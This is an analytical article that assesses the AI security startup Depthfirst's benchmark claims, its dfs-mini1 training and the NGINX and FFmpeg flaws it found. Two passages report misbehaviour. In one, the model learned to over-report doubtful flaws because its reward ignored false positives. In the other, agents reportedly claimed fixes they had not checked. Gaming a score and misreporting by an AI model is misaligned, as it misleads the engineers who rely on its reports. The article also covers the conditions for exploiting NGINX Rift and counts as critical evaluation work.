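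The missing details could change the result a lot. The older tool may have run with only its standard rules and none written for the application. The history of the code matters too. Suppose the clinic's supplier has used a static analysis tool for five years and fixed every flaw it reported. If that tool and Depthfirst's platform then scan the same code, the old tool will find almost nothing, because the flaws it is good at finding have already been fixed. The comparison would be accurate, and useful to that supplier, but it would make the old tool look much worse than it is.

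Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, tried AI models on its own code. The models produced more false positives in memory-unsafe languages such as C, in which a faulty program can read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Cloudflare also found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some even if the code has none.

A count of true positives also depends on who decides what qualifies. Depthfirst says its agents try to trigger each suspected flaw before a customer sees it. If the company counted every flaw its agents triggered as real, the product's own tests determined the count. A customer's engineers might have rejected some of those reports, for instance because only an administrator could cause the problem.

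### The same figures with two different baselines

Even if both figures are correct, they don't show how good the product is. Suppose an older tool makes 100 reports on a program. The table shows what happens if a new tool finds eight times as many real flaws and raises 85% fewer false alarms.

| | Real flaws | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, older tool | 10 | 90 | 10% |
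| Program A, new tool | 80 | about 14 | about 86% |
| Program B, older tool | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Program B, new tool | 8 | about 15 | about 35% |

About six in seven of the new tool's reports on program A are real, which would be outstanding, but nearly two in three of its reports on program B are false. If each program has 100 real flaws, the tool misses 20 in program A and 92 in program B. Depthfirst could truthfully advertise the same two figures for either program.

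The 85% could also be a reduction in the share of reports that are false rather than in the number of false reports. On program B, that share would then fall from 99% to about 15%, and precision would be 85% instead of 35%.

Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. If a million people take the test, it gives a positive result to 99 of the 100 who are ill and to 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of those who test positive have the disease. Real flaws are similarly rare in old, carefully reviewed code, so a tool that is precise on a startup's hurriedly written code may produce mostly false alarms on a bank's older code.

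If both tools scanned the same code, the factor of eight means the older one found at most 12.5% of the real flaws, since no tool can find more than all of them.

### "Many orders of magnitude higher recall"

In its Series B announcement in March, Depthfirst claimed "many orders of magnitude higher recall" than other approaches, with a small fraction of the noise. It gave no numbers and didn't name the other approaches.

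"Many" orders of magnitude should mean at least three, or a factor of 1,000, since each is a factor of ten. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the other approaches would have found at most 0.1% of the flaws, or one in 1,000. It is hard to see why anyone would have paid for a tool that found so few.

The claim also fits poorly with January's. When two tools scan the same code, the total number of flaws is the same for both, so the ratio of their true positives equals the ratio of their recall. January's figure therefore means eight times the recall, which is less than one order of magnitude. To get from eight to 1,000 times the recall of the same tools, Depthfirst would have had to improve its own recall 125-fold in eleven weeks, which is possible only if its platform was finding less than 1% of flaws in January.

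The company may have measured something narrower in March, such as missing authorization checks, and a rule-based tool may find almost none of those. More likely, the announcement uses "orders of magnitude" to mean "much". Either way, a customer can't use the claim to estimate how many flaws the platform would find.

### What CyberGym measures

CyberGym is a better basis for a claim because its method is public. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found all of them, and the projects' maintainers had fixed them.

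For each task, an agent gets a program's code from before a flaw was fixed and a short description of the flaw, which typically includes its approximate location and cause. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the program. The researchers run this input on the unfixed and fixed versions, both with added checks that stop the program if it misuses memory. The agent succeeds only if the unfixed version crashes and the fixed one doesn't. This rules out most unrelated crashes, and nobody has to judge whether a report is convincing.

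But the agent is told that the flaw exists and roughly where it is, whereas a customer pays Depthfirst to find flaws nobody knows about. The standard version of the test is Level 1. The agent gets more help at Levels 2 and 3, and it doesn't get the description at Level 0. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws at Level 1 but only 3.5% at Level 0.

CyberGym also covers only memory errors, almost all in C or C++ programs. The clinic's missing check never crashes the software, so CyberGym can't include flaws like it, though Depthfirst presents finding such flaws as its product's strength. Because every task contains a real flaw, a CyberGym score doesn't show how often a tool raises false alarms.

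### How Depthfirst got its 90%

Depthfirst's announcement measured the improvement against "its previous benchmarks", which seems to mean the company's own earlier score, but its investor Accel put the improvement at roughly 90% over "comparable systems".

Depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* gives a fuller account. Its system solved about 53% of roughly 1,320 tasks, and the company compared this with the score of about 28% that Anthropic had published for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference is 25 percentage points, a relative increase of about 90%. Accel left out Depthfirst's warning that its system, which it had designed specifically for CyberGym, was not "one-to-one comparable" with more general agents.

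Depthfirst had developed the system on 50 other tasks, and its scores on them show where the gain came from. Its basic agent solved about 22% with Sonnet 4.5 and 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5. Better instructions about how the test worked raised the GPT-5 score to almost 38%. Letting the agent observe the program as it ran raised it to 41%, and dividing the work among several agents raised it to about 51%. The model stayed the same, so the rise from 30% to about 51% came from a better harness. This is good evidence that the company can build agents, although each task counts for two percentage points, so a step as small as the one from 38% to 41% could be luck.

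Depthfirst left out about 130 tasks that came in a less convenient format, but this can't explain the result, because the system would still have solved about 46% of the full set even if it had failed every task outside the final test. Depthfirst ran the evaluation itself, but it checked every answer on the unmodified program.

The timing is a bigger problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, after Depthfirst's evaluation but seven weeks before the funding announcement, and reported a score of 50%. Depthfirst acknowledged this in an update to its article. Its own score of 53% is a relative improvement of 6% over Opus 4.5. The company argued that the gains from better models and better harnesses add together, so its system would also benefit from the new model. That is plausible, but Depthfirst did not report a score with Opus 4.5.

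### CyberGym scores in late 2026

Scores have since risen so far that 53% is no longer impressive. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026. In August the security company TrendAI announced 97% for a system that combines seven models with conventional fuzzing. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* lists the Chinese security company Sangfor at 93.2%, Microsoft at 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%. By November, scores above 80% had become routine on CyberGym and similar tests, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

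Some of this progress is specific to the test. TrendAI developed its system over 60 rounds, and the system kept a record of what had worked in more than 180 software projects, which would not include a customer's private code. The leaderboard that Wang and colleagues maintain also counts a task as solved if any one attempt succeeds. A system with a 50% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would score about 94% with four independent attempts.

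Newer models' training data may also have included descriptions of the flaws, which were all public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues checked for this in 2025 and found no significant difference in results between flaws disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff. However, at most 142 flaws were disclosed after any model's cutoff, too few to rule out a modest effect. OpenAI built new tests for GPT-6 Astra because of this concern, including one dated June to August 2026.

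Depthfirst now wants the industry to stop relying on Level 1. Its *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, published in August, argues that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the test, and that some of the remaining failures come from faults in the tasks. It calls for tests in which agents search for unknown flaws and testers count false positives. These criticisms are sound and also apply to the figure Depthfirst advertised in January, though a company whose published score is 53% has an obvious reason to prefer another test. Depthfirst says it has built a broader test for internal use and plans to publish more about its method.

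### What AngelList and Moveworks reported

The announcement also quoted two customers. Alberto Martinez, AngelList's head of security, said the product felt like an additional senior engineer and had "doubled the efficiency" of the security engineering team. According to Accel, Martinez also credited it with cutting the team's security engineering load by 70%.

If both figures measure the same thing, they conflict. Cutting the time for the same work by 70% would make a team more than three times as efficient, while doubling its efficiency would cut the time by only half. Both figures could be right if the 70% applies to only part of the job. For example, if checking reports took five of every seven working hours and that time fell by 70%, the team's total hours would fall by half. But neither Depthfirst nor Accel explained what AngelList had measured, or over what period.

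Damian Hasse, Moveworks's chief information security officer, reported "a measurable lift in code quality and review efficiency" but gave no measurement.

These statements are still some evidence for the product, since Martinez and Hasse run security at their companies and put their names to their praise. It presumably found flaws their teams cared about without raising too many false alarms. But their engineers can tell from the platform's reports only what share of the reported flaws are real, not how many flaws it missed.

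It was also early, when Depthfirst's product had been on the market for three or four months. A good new tool finds the most when it first scans a large body of old code. A customer's opinion after two years, when the platform is mostly checking new changes, would be more informative. So would the opinion of a company that tried the product and didn't buy it.

### A test that would settle the matter

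A university group or an independent testing company could measure what Depthfirst's figures leave out, but it would need code with flaws that the testers know about and the AI models have never seen. BB Arena, a test of AI models on web applications, uses 100 private targets for this reason. In late November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved only 22 of them. This result isn't directly comparable with CyberGym scores, since BB Arena's agents can't read the source code and must complete all four stages of each task. But it shows that a high CyberGym score is a poor guide to performance on web applications, which are closer to what Depthfirst's customers build.

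The test should also cover many kinds of flaws, including missing checks like the clinic's. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. They cover nine of the ten categories in a widely used list of web security risks. The payments let testers tell whether a tool finds serious flaws or just many trivial ones.

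Testers would have to ask each tool for every flaw it can find. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave agents code without any description and asked them to find a flaw, prove it and fix it. With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, the best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded on 65.9% of 920 tasks. It fixed the flaw the researchers had in mind on only 22.2%, because agents often found a different one. Counting those other flaws as false alarms would underestimate precision, and counting them as hits would overestimate recall.

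Depthfirst's platform should be tested against a static analysis tool configured by the tool's maker, and against an ordinary coding agent using a current frontier model. Each would get the same code and budget, and run several times because agents' results vary. Vals AI's *CyberBench*, which tests how well models find and patch flaws, reports the cost per test as well as the score. In November 2026, GPT-6 Sol scored 78% at $1.34 per test, while the leader, Wonder, scored 80% at $3.66.

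Security engineers would then judge the reports without knowing which tool had produced them. The tools' own assessments wouldn't be enough, because Shi and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported fixing a flaw without checking. The testers would publish how many real flaws each tool found and missed, and how many false alarms it raised.

A customer in late 2026 would care most about the comparison with the coding agent. If Depthfirst's platform found eight times as many flaws as the static analysis tool but no more than the coding agent, the claim made in January would be true, but the customer would still have little reason to buy the platform.

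## How was Depthfirst's own AI model trained, and how well did it do?

On 31 March 2026, the day it announced its Series B, Depthfirst introduced dfs-mini1, the first AI model of its own. dfs-mini1 looks for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In the funding announcement, Depthfirst said the model "outperformed frontier models while running at 10x to 30x lower cost". Depthfirst's technical article, *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning*, adds that dfs-mini1 had eight attempts at each task, a condition the announcement left out.

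Depthfirst started from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Open-weight means that anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and train it further. Building a model of that size from scratch costs millions of dollars, so a startup would normally begin with someone else's.

### What is a smart contract?

A smart contract runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement. Every computer carries out the same transactions and gets the same result, so users don't need a bank to settle who owns what. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the assets that smart contracts protect at more than $100 billion.

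Suppose a group of friends keeps its savings in a smart contract. Each friend can withdraw their own deposit, and a treasurer can move the whole pool. If the programmer forgot to check that whoever moves the pool is the treasurer, any stranger can take everything. This flaw is much like the clinic's missing check, but the money is gone within seconds, and normally nobody can reverse the payment.

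Developers therefore often pay for an audit before they release a smart contract. Some hire a security firm, while others hold a contest on a platform such as Code4rena, where independent auditors race to find flaws within a fixed period (Peng, Wu and Zhou, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, 2026). Many of the resulting reports are public. Each one pairs a body of code with the flaws that experts found in it, which is what a company needs to train and test a model. These reports probably explain why Depthfirst began with smart contracts, since none of its seven named customers is known for writing them.

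### Learning from old audits

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each of a model's attempts at a task, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the behavior in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task. After many attempts, it may have learned useful behaviors that no programmer thought of, along with bad ones that happen to score well.

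Each of dfs-mini1's training tasks was a project from an old audit. The agent received the code and a command line, and had to report the flaws it found. Depthfirst based the reward on coverage, the share of the known flaws that the agent detected. If the human auditors had found ten flaws, an attempt that finds four gets a higher reward than one that finds three, so training strengthens whatever led the agent to the fourth. If only a perfect report earned a reward, nearly every attempt would get nothing, and the model would have little to learn from.

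None of the training projects appears in EVMbench, the test that Depthfirst used afterwards. They contained 50% more code on average than EVMbench's projects, came from several audit platforms and covered four programming languages, while EVMbench covers one. This variety makes the model less likely to have learned only the quirks of the test.

Depthfirst also limited the model's working memory to about 32,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. That is roughly 24,000 words, much less than gpt-oss-120b can handle and far less than a large program contains. From time to time, the agent had to replace its notes with a summary. As training went on, it took more steps and wrote shorter, more frequent summaries. Depthfirst suggests that a small memory may do little harm, because language models tend to reason worse as the text they are given grows. That may be true, but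 Depthfirst doesn't describe a version trained with a larger memory for comparison.

The agent also kept trying to install static analysis tools. Depthfirst found that it then fixated on their warnings, which were almost always false positives, so the company discouraged this during training.

### What does EVMbench test?

OpenAI, the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released the benchmark EVMbench on 18 February 2026, six weeks before Depthfirst announced dfs-mini1. EVM stands for Ethereum Virtual Machine, the system that runs smart contracts on Ethereum and many other blockchains. EVMbench tests AI agents on 120 serious flaws drawn from 40 audits, most of which were Code4rena contests.

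EVMbench has three kinds of task. In the first, an agent audits the code and writes a report. In the second, it changes the code to remove a flaw without breaking anything else. In the third, it attacks a smart contract on a private test blockchain and tries to take the money. The table shows how many flaws each task used and the best scores at launch, which Cantina listed in *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*.

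| Task | Flaws | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

Agents were better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but the exploit task used a smaller, selected set. OpenAI also found that agents do best when the goal is explicit, and an agent told to take the money has a clear sign that it has finished. In the detection task, agents sometimes stopped after finding a single flaw. Depthfirst's training discouraged this because the reward rose with each additional flaw the agent found. Some of dfs-mini1's improvement may therefore come from continuing to search after the first flaw.

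Depthfirst used only the detection task, in which another AI model reads the agent's report and decides which of the listed flaws it contains. The score is recall, the share of the listed flaws that the agent found. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't reliably tell whether any other flaw in the report is a false alarm or a real flaw that the auditors missed, so extra findings, including doubtful guesses, don't affect the score.

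The list of flaws has mistakes too. OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart contract auditor, reviewed the most recent part of the benchmark and concluded that at least four of the listed flaws don't work as described. In one case, the supposed attack relied on a kind of arithmetic error that the programming language now blocks automatically. An agent that correctly ignored all four would lose more than three percentage points. OpenAI's announcement now gives a total of 117 flaws and a best exploit score of 71.0%, with no explanation for the change.

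As with CyberGym, models may have memorized some of the answers in EVMbench. OpenZeppelin pointed out that most of the audit reports were already public when AI companies trained the models. This probably didn't give dfs-mini1 an unfair advantage, since gpt-oss-120b is older than most of the models in the February results and had seen no more recent reports than they had.

### Eight attempts against one

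Depthfirst doesn't say how many attempts the other models got in its comparison, but it was probably one. Peng and colleagues note that EVMbench's creators ran each agent once on each task. If Depthfirst used the published scores, it compared the best of eight attempts by its own model with a single attempt by each rival. Depthfirst may instead have run the other models itself, perhaps more than once, but then it would have had good reason to say so.

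A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. The CyberGym leaderboard counts any success among k attempts, a measure called pass@k. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of missing the flaw eight times in a row is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Eight attempts therefore raise its chance of finding the flaw from 20% to about 83%, even though the model is no better at finding flaws.

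False alarms also add up across attempts. Suppose a program has 20 real flaws, the model has a 20% chance of finding each one per attempt, and every attempt adds 16 new false alarms. The table shows the average result of combining all the reports.

| Attempts | Real flaws found | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 16 | 20% |
| 2 | about 7 | 36% | 32 | about 18% |
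| 4 | about 12 | 59% | 64 | about 16% |
| 8 | about 17 | 83% | 128 | about 12% |

An engineer who needs half an hour per report would spend 10 hours on the results of one attempt and about 72 hours on the results of eight. The EVMbench score would reflect only the rise in recall from 20% to 83%.

This example is simplified. A model may raise many of the same false alarms in each attempt, so the total would grow more slowly. It also finds many of the same flaws each time, because some are easy for it and others are beyond it. If the model had a 40% chance of finding each flaw in one half and no chance of finding the rest, its recall would still be 20% in one attempt, but only 49% after eight.

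Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports results for a model that fixes software bugs and was also trained by reinforcement learning. The model solved 42.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 71.0% in at least one of 16 attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been close to 100%. In practice, the system would have to choose among its own attempts, and it scored 59% when the developers tested this. The 12-point gap came from tasks where the system produced a correct answer but didn't pick it.

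Depthfirst didn't have to make this choice on EVMbench. As it points out in its article, the benchmark doesn't penalize false positives, so the company could combine the findings from all eight attempts without deciding which to trust. A fairly weak model can score well this way. With eight independent attempts, a model might need to find only about 7% of the flaws in each to match the 45.6% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at launch. dfs-mini1 is probably much better than that, but its eight-attempt result can't show how much better.

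### Was it cheaper?

Depthfirst can reasonably defend the eight attempts because they were cheap. The company calculated that all eight together cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as the other models, so each attempt cost on average between 1/80 and 1/240 as much as a rival's result. A customer with a fixed budget cares how many flaws it can find for the money, not how many attempts that takes.

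Depthfirst gives two reasons for the low cost. The agent finished its work in fewer or shorter steps, and gpt-oss-120b is cheap to run, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Anyone who downloads the model can get the same low running cost. Depthfirst's own contribution was making such a cheap model good enough to compete, which is a useful result if it holds up.

The comparison leaves out the cost of training, which matters less as more customers use the model. It also leaves out the cost of checking the reports. If an engineer earns $100 an hour and spends half an hour on each report, 100 extra false alarms would cost $5,000, far more than a saving of a few dollars on computing. So the claim about cost depends on how well something else, such as another AI agent, can filter the reports before a person sees them.

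### Training made the model report more

Depthfirst acknowledges that dfs-mini1 learned to report "significantly more vulnerabilities per task", and that the number kept rising with more training. It also says that training mainly for recall produces more false positives, which then need to be filtered out. This is as expected, because reporting a real flaw raised the model's score and reporting a false one didn't lower it, so training encouraged the model to include doubtful guesses.

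Depthfirst deserves credit for publishing this. The weakness may matter less in the company's product than in a model that people use on its own, because the platform is supposed to test suspected flaws before customers see them. A first stage that reports too much can work well with a strict second stage, because the second can remove false alarms but can't recover flaws that the first missed. However, Depthfirst didn't report how many of dfs-mini1's findings would pass such a filter, or what the filtering would cost.

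The company planned to reward precision as well as recall in later training. It also planned to train agents to prove each flaw by exploiting it in a test environment, so that the same model would learn to find flaws and check them.

### Does the training help with ordinary software?

Most of Depthfirst's customers build websites and business software, so a model that could audit only smart contracts would be of little use to them. The company therefore tested dfs-mini1 on Deep Vulnerable Hard, an internal benchmark made from old CVE records that covers several programming languages and many kinds of flaws. The harness, instructions and code were all new to the model.

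dfs-mini1 did "considerably" better than gpt-oss-120b without the extra training, both with one attempt and with three. Depthfirst argues that auditing a smart contract and auditing a website take the same kind of reasoning. In both cases, the agent has to follow information that a stranger controls through the program and notice where a check is missing. The clinic's flaw is one of the web flaws that the company has in mind. Its researchers also read through records of the agent's work and thought they saw this reasoning rather than memorized patterns.

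The idea is plausible. One strength of the comparison is that both models started with the same knowledge, so any old CVE records that gpt-oss-120b had memorized would have helped both.

But the model may have scored higher by guessing more, without understanding the code any better. Depthfirst had already found that training made the model report more flaws per task. If Deep Vulnerable Hard also measures only recall, more guesses will raise the score, even in a single attempt. Counting false positives for both models would help separate the two explanations. The test also compares dfs-mini1 only with its own starting point, so even if the improvement is real, the model could still be well behind a frontier model on ordinary software. In its funding announcement, Depthfirst called the evidence "preliminary", which seems right.

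### An independent repeat of EVMbench

Between 28 February and 8 March 2026, Peng and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the security company BlockSec reran EVMbench with more models and harnesses. The 26 combinations they tested don't include dfs-mini1 because Depthfirst hadn't announced it yet. Their results still show how much a claim to have beaten every frontier model depends on the details of the comparison.

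Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, finding 57 of the 120 flaws, or 47.5%, close to the best score of 45.6% in the original test. But many of the other rankings were unstable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro found 16.7% of the flaws and came last, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 35.0% and came fourth. Three models ran in more than one harness, and an open-source harness beat the model maker's own in five of six comparisons, by up to five percentage points. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 27.5% with a shorter reasoning setting and 22.5% with a longer one. Most combinations ran only once, so some of these differences are probably luck.

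The researchers also tested the AI judge by giving it deliberately wrong reports. GPT-5, the judge in the original test, accepted 3 out of 120, and newer models accepted only one. The judge therefore works well, although it can only compare a report with its list.

Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026 to rule out memorized answers. By then, all the models they tested on these attacks were finished or about to be released. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade, or 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools, which had come second on EVMbench, came last with 30%. All or nearly all the agents found the flaw in six cases, and none found it in four.

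The 65% is higher than the same model's score on EVMbench, which is weak evidence against memorization. The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, because each new case had only one flaw to find, and attackers had already found it. With so few cases, one more success would have raised the score by five points.

Agents did much worse when they had to carry out the attacks. Five agents each got six hours per case on a private copy of the blockchain, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The EVMbench paper concluded that finding flaws was the main difficulty and exploiting them was comparatively easy. Peng and colleagues found the opposite on real cases, although their test was harder, with no hints and more realistic conditions.

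This result matters for Depthfirst's plan to filter flaws by whether they can be exploited. A platform that kept only the flaws these agents could exploit for profit would have discarded all 13 that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly detected. Showing that a flaw exists is easier than profiting from it, so a filter that required only the former would discard fewer. The agents also used models from early 2026, and newer ones are likely to do better.

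Peng and colleagues concluded that AI agents can make a useful first pass but can't replace human auditors. BlockSec sells smart contract security services and benefits if customers agree, but the researchers published their data and scripts, so others can check the work.

### Scores since March

Any lead dfs-mini1 had in March was soon in doubt. On 29 April, Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reported that the company's auditing tool had found 67% of the benchmark's flaws, down from 74% before a second stage filtered out doubtful reports. Nethermind ran the test itself, and it couldn't calculate how many false alarms the filter had removed, because EVMbench lists only some of the flaws in each project. Even so, a score taken after filtering is closer to what a customer would get than one that combines the reports of eight attempts.

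General-purpose models have improved more slowly on this test. In September, *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reported a score of 51.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, only about four points above Opus 4.6's result in March. In the same study, Opus 4.8 made 308 reports, of which 62 (20.1%) matched a listed flaw. Some of the other 246 may describe real flaws that aren't on the list, so the true precision could be higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, made slightly more reports, but only 32 of them matched. Giving Opus 4.8 written auditing advice raised its matches from 62 to 64 and its reports from 308 to 340.

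Depthfirst has since announced a newer model, dfs-large1. On 19 August it published *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), which describes the company's own benchmark of 910 flaws in 253 codebases, including websites, low-level software and smart contracts. Its chart of detection scores compares dfs-large1 with models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but doesn't include dfs-mini1.

The new benchmark addresses the main weakness of EVMbench by estimating precision as well as recall. Depthfirst now warns that "optimizing for recall alone encourages unnecessary overreporting", which is what happened with dfs-mini1. The benchmark uses 27 examples from popular open-source projects. In each, somebody found and fixed a flaw, and nobody reported another in the same file for at least nine months. Depthfirst assumes that such a file probably has no other flaws, so if an agent reports a second one, the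 report is probably false. Human researchers also reviewed the unexpected findings from the first runs, and their corrections changed the measured precision by less than 5%.

Depthfirst found that models with higher recall generally had lower precision. The stronger models wrote more reports, and many of these described attacks that needed unlikely conditions or would do little harm. Over-reporting is therefore common among models, though Depthfirst's training increased it in dfs-mini1.

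Depthfirst ran most of the competing models in its own harness, which may suit some of them better than others. It also keeps the test examples private, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers but prevents outsiders from repeating the comparison between dfs-large1 and the other models.

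## Which flaws has Depthfirst found in widely used software?

Depthfirst's findings in public software are easier to check than its benchmark scores, because the software's maintainers decide whether a report is right and have little reason to favor the company. By June 2026, maintainers had confirmed flaws it found in NGINX, which delivers web pages, and FFmpeg, which handles audio and video. Much of the internet depends on both programs.

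### Four flaws in NGINX

NGINX is a web server, a program that receives requests from browsers and sends back web pages. Nearly a third of all websites use it. The company F5 maintains NGINX, which has a free, open-source version and a paid version called NGINX Plus.

According to Depthfirst's *NGINX Rift*, two employees were discussing the weakest point in the company's own systems in mid-April 2026 when one became curious about NGINX, the web server underneath. On 18 April, Depthfirst analyzed NGINX's source code with an internal system built for low-level software. Within six hours, it reported five memory flaws, the kind that CyberGym tests. Depthfirst sent all five to NGINX on 21 April, and NGINX confirmed four of them three days later.

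| CVE number | Effect | CVSS score | NGINX's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42945 | Crash or, under some conditions, takeover | 9.2 (critical) | Medium |
| CVE-2026-42946 | Crash | 8.3 (high) | Medium |
| CVE-2026-40701 | NGINX uses memory it has already released | 6.3 (medium) | Medium |
| CVE-2026-42934 | NGINX reads two bytes it shouldn't | 6.3 (medium) | Low |

Depthfirst named the first flaw in the table NGINX Rift. It entered the code in 2008 and went undetected through 18 years of testing and review. The last flaw goes back to an even earlier version but does much less harm.

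F5 published its advisory and the fixes on 13 May, 22 days after Depthfirst's report. NGINX Rift affects open-source versions 0.6.27 to 1.30.0, NGINX Plus R32 to R36 and several other F5 products that contain NGINX. F5 fixed the open-source program in versions 1.30.1 and 1.31.0, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that F5 planned no fixes for versions 0.6.27 to 0.9.7. Some of the other products had no fix of their own on 13 May, and F5 suggested changing settings for customers who couldn't upgrade immediately.

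### How serious was NGINX Rift?

The score of 9.2 comes from the newest version of the scoring system. An older version gives 8.1, which is high rather than critical, and NGINX rates the flaw "medium" in its advisories. The ratings probably differ because the worst outcome is severe but depends on several conditions.

In *NGINX ngx_http_rewrite_module vulnerability CVE-2026-42945*, a post to a public mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quoted F5's advisory on when the flaw can be exploited. The server must use a certain combination of settings, and the attack also depends on circumstances the attacker doesn't control. An attack usually makes one of NGINX's processes crash and restart. An attacker could run their own code on the server only if address space layout randomization (ASLR) were turned off. ASLR puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where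 to find it.

Modern operating systems turn ASLR on by default. AlmaLinux, which produces a version of Linux, considered a takeover possible but difficult with ASLR on, and thought an attacker could reliably cause a crash, according to iTnews' *F5 patches 18-year-old AI-found 'Rift' vulnerability in NGINX web server*. An attacker who keeps crashing the server can still keep a website offline.

Depthfirst's publicity was less careful than F5's advisory. In its technical article, Depthfirst made clear that its takeover demonstration ran with ASLR off. But on a shorter page, also called *NGINX Rift*, it wrote that a single request could let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server, and it didn't mention ASLR.

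F5's first description also slightly understated the risk. By 27 June the official record, as copied in *CVE-2026-42945* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, included a second route to a takeover, in which an attacker gets around ASLR to run code. Depthfirst had suggested in May that this was possible in theory but had not demonstrated it.

### What the platform did alone

Depthfirst says its platform found NGINX Rift "autonomously", which seems fair for the discovery itself. An employee chose the target and started the scan with one click. The system then searched the code, described each suspected flaw, explained its cause and produced an input that demonstrated it.

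People did most of the work that followed. Depthfirst's staff briefly reviewed the five reports and sent them to NGINX. They then spent part of the next two weeks investigating how much damage an attacker could do, and developed the takeover demonstration. They told NGINX about it on 28 April and shared it on 5 May. F5's staff confirmed the flaws and fixed them.

Four of the five reports were confirmed, a precision of 80%, which is very good for such old and heavily tested code. But five reports from one scan are too few to give a reliable rate, and Depthfirst chose to publicize this scan. It didn't disclose how many other projects it had scanned without finding anything, or what the NGINX scan cost.

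The AI model Claude had already found another flaw in NGINX, CVE-2026-27654, which Cherni and Duong (2026) described in *Claude + Humans vs nginx* eight days before Depthfirst's scan. The two researchers also discussed the work left for people when an AI's first report is already correct, such as establishing whether a crash can become a real attack. Depthfirst's staff did the same kind of work on NGINX Rift.

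### Attackers tried it within three days

Depthfirst published its technical article and demonstration code on 13 May, the same day F5 released its fixes. Depthfirst knew of no attacks at that point. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organizations about the flaw on 15 May in *CVE-2026-42945 affecting NGINX* (2026).

The first recorded attempts came the next day. The security company VulnCheck detected them on its canary systems, decoys that attract attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)*. VulnCheck also counted about 5.7 million servers on the public internet running a potentially vulnerable version of NGINX. It expected far fewer to be exploitable, because many don't use the settings the attack requires.

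An attempt on a decoy shows that someone is trying the attack, but not that it has worked on a real website. GCVE (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities, has stronger evidence in an entry dated 19 May, which reports successful exploitation with 70% confidence. According to that entry, last updated in June, CISA had not yet added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Neither GCVE nor Help Net Security named a victim.

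Depthfirst followed the main rule of coordinated disclosure by waiting for a fix, but releasing working attack code on the same day is harder to defend. Administrators can use such code to test their servers, and a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from F5's fix anyway. But the code let less skilled attackers skip that work when almost nobody had had time to install the fix. If Depthfirst had held the code back for a week or two, it would have lost some publicity, but administrators would have had more time to install the fix.

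### Twelve flaws in FFmpeg, then 21

Browsers, phones and streaming services use FFmpeg to read and convert audio and video. It has about 1.5 million lines of C code for hundreds of file formats, some of them obscure, so a malicious video file can reach code that few people have examined.

Researchers have found flaws in FFmpeg for many years. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) described the results of fuzzing it in Google's data centers. More recently, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found 13 flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos, then its most advanced model, had found others, including one that was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg publicly thanked Anthropic for its patches.

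Depthfirst scanned FFmpeg after both companies had. In May, when it launched a program of free credits for open-source projects, it announced that it had found 12 more memory flaws, some in code from 2009. It said its platform had found and verified all of them and written the patches that FFmpeg's maintainers applied. In the NGINX case, by contrast, F5 wrote the fixes.

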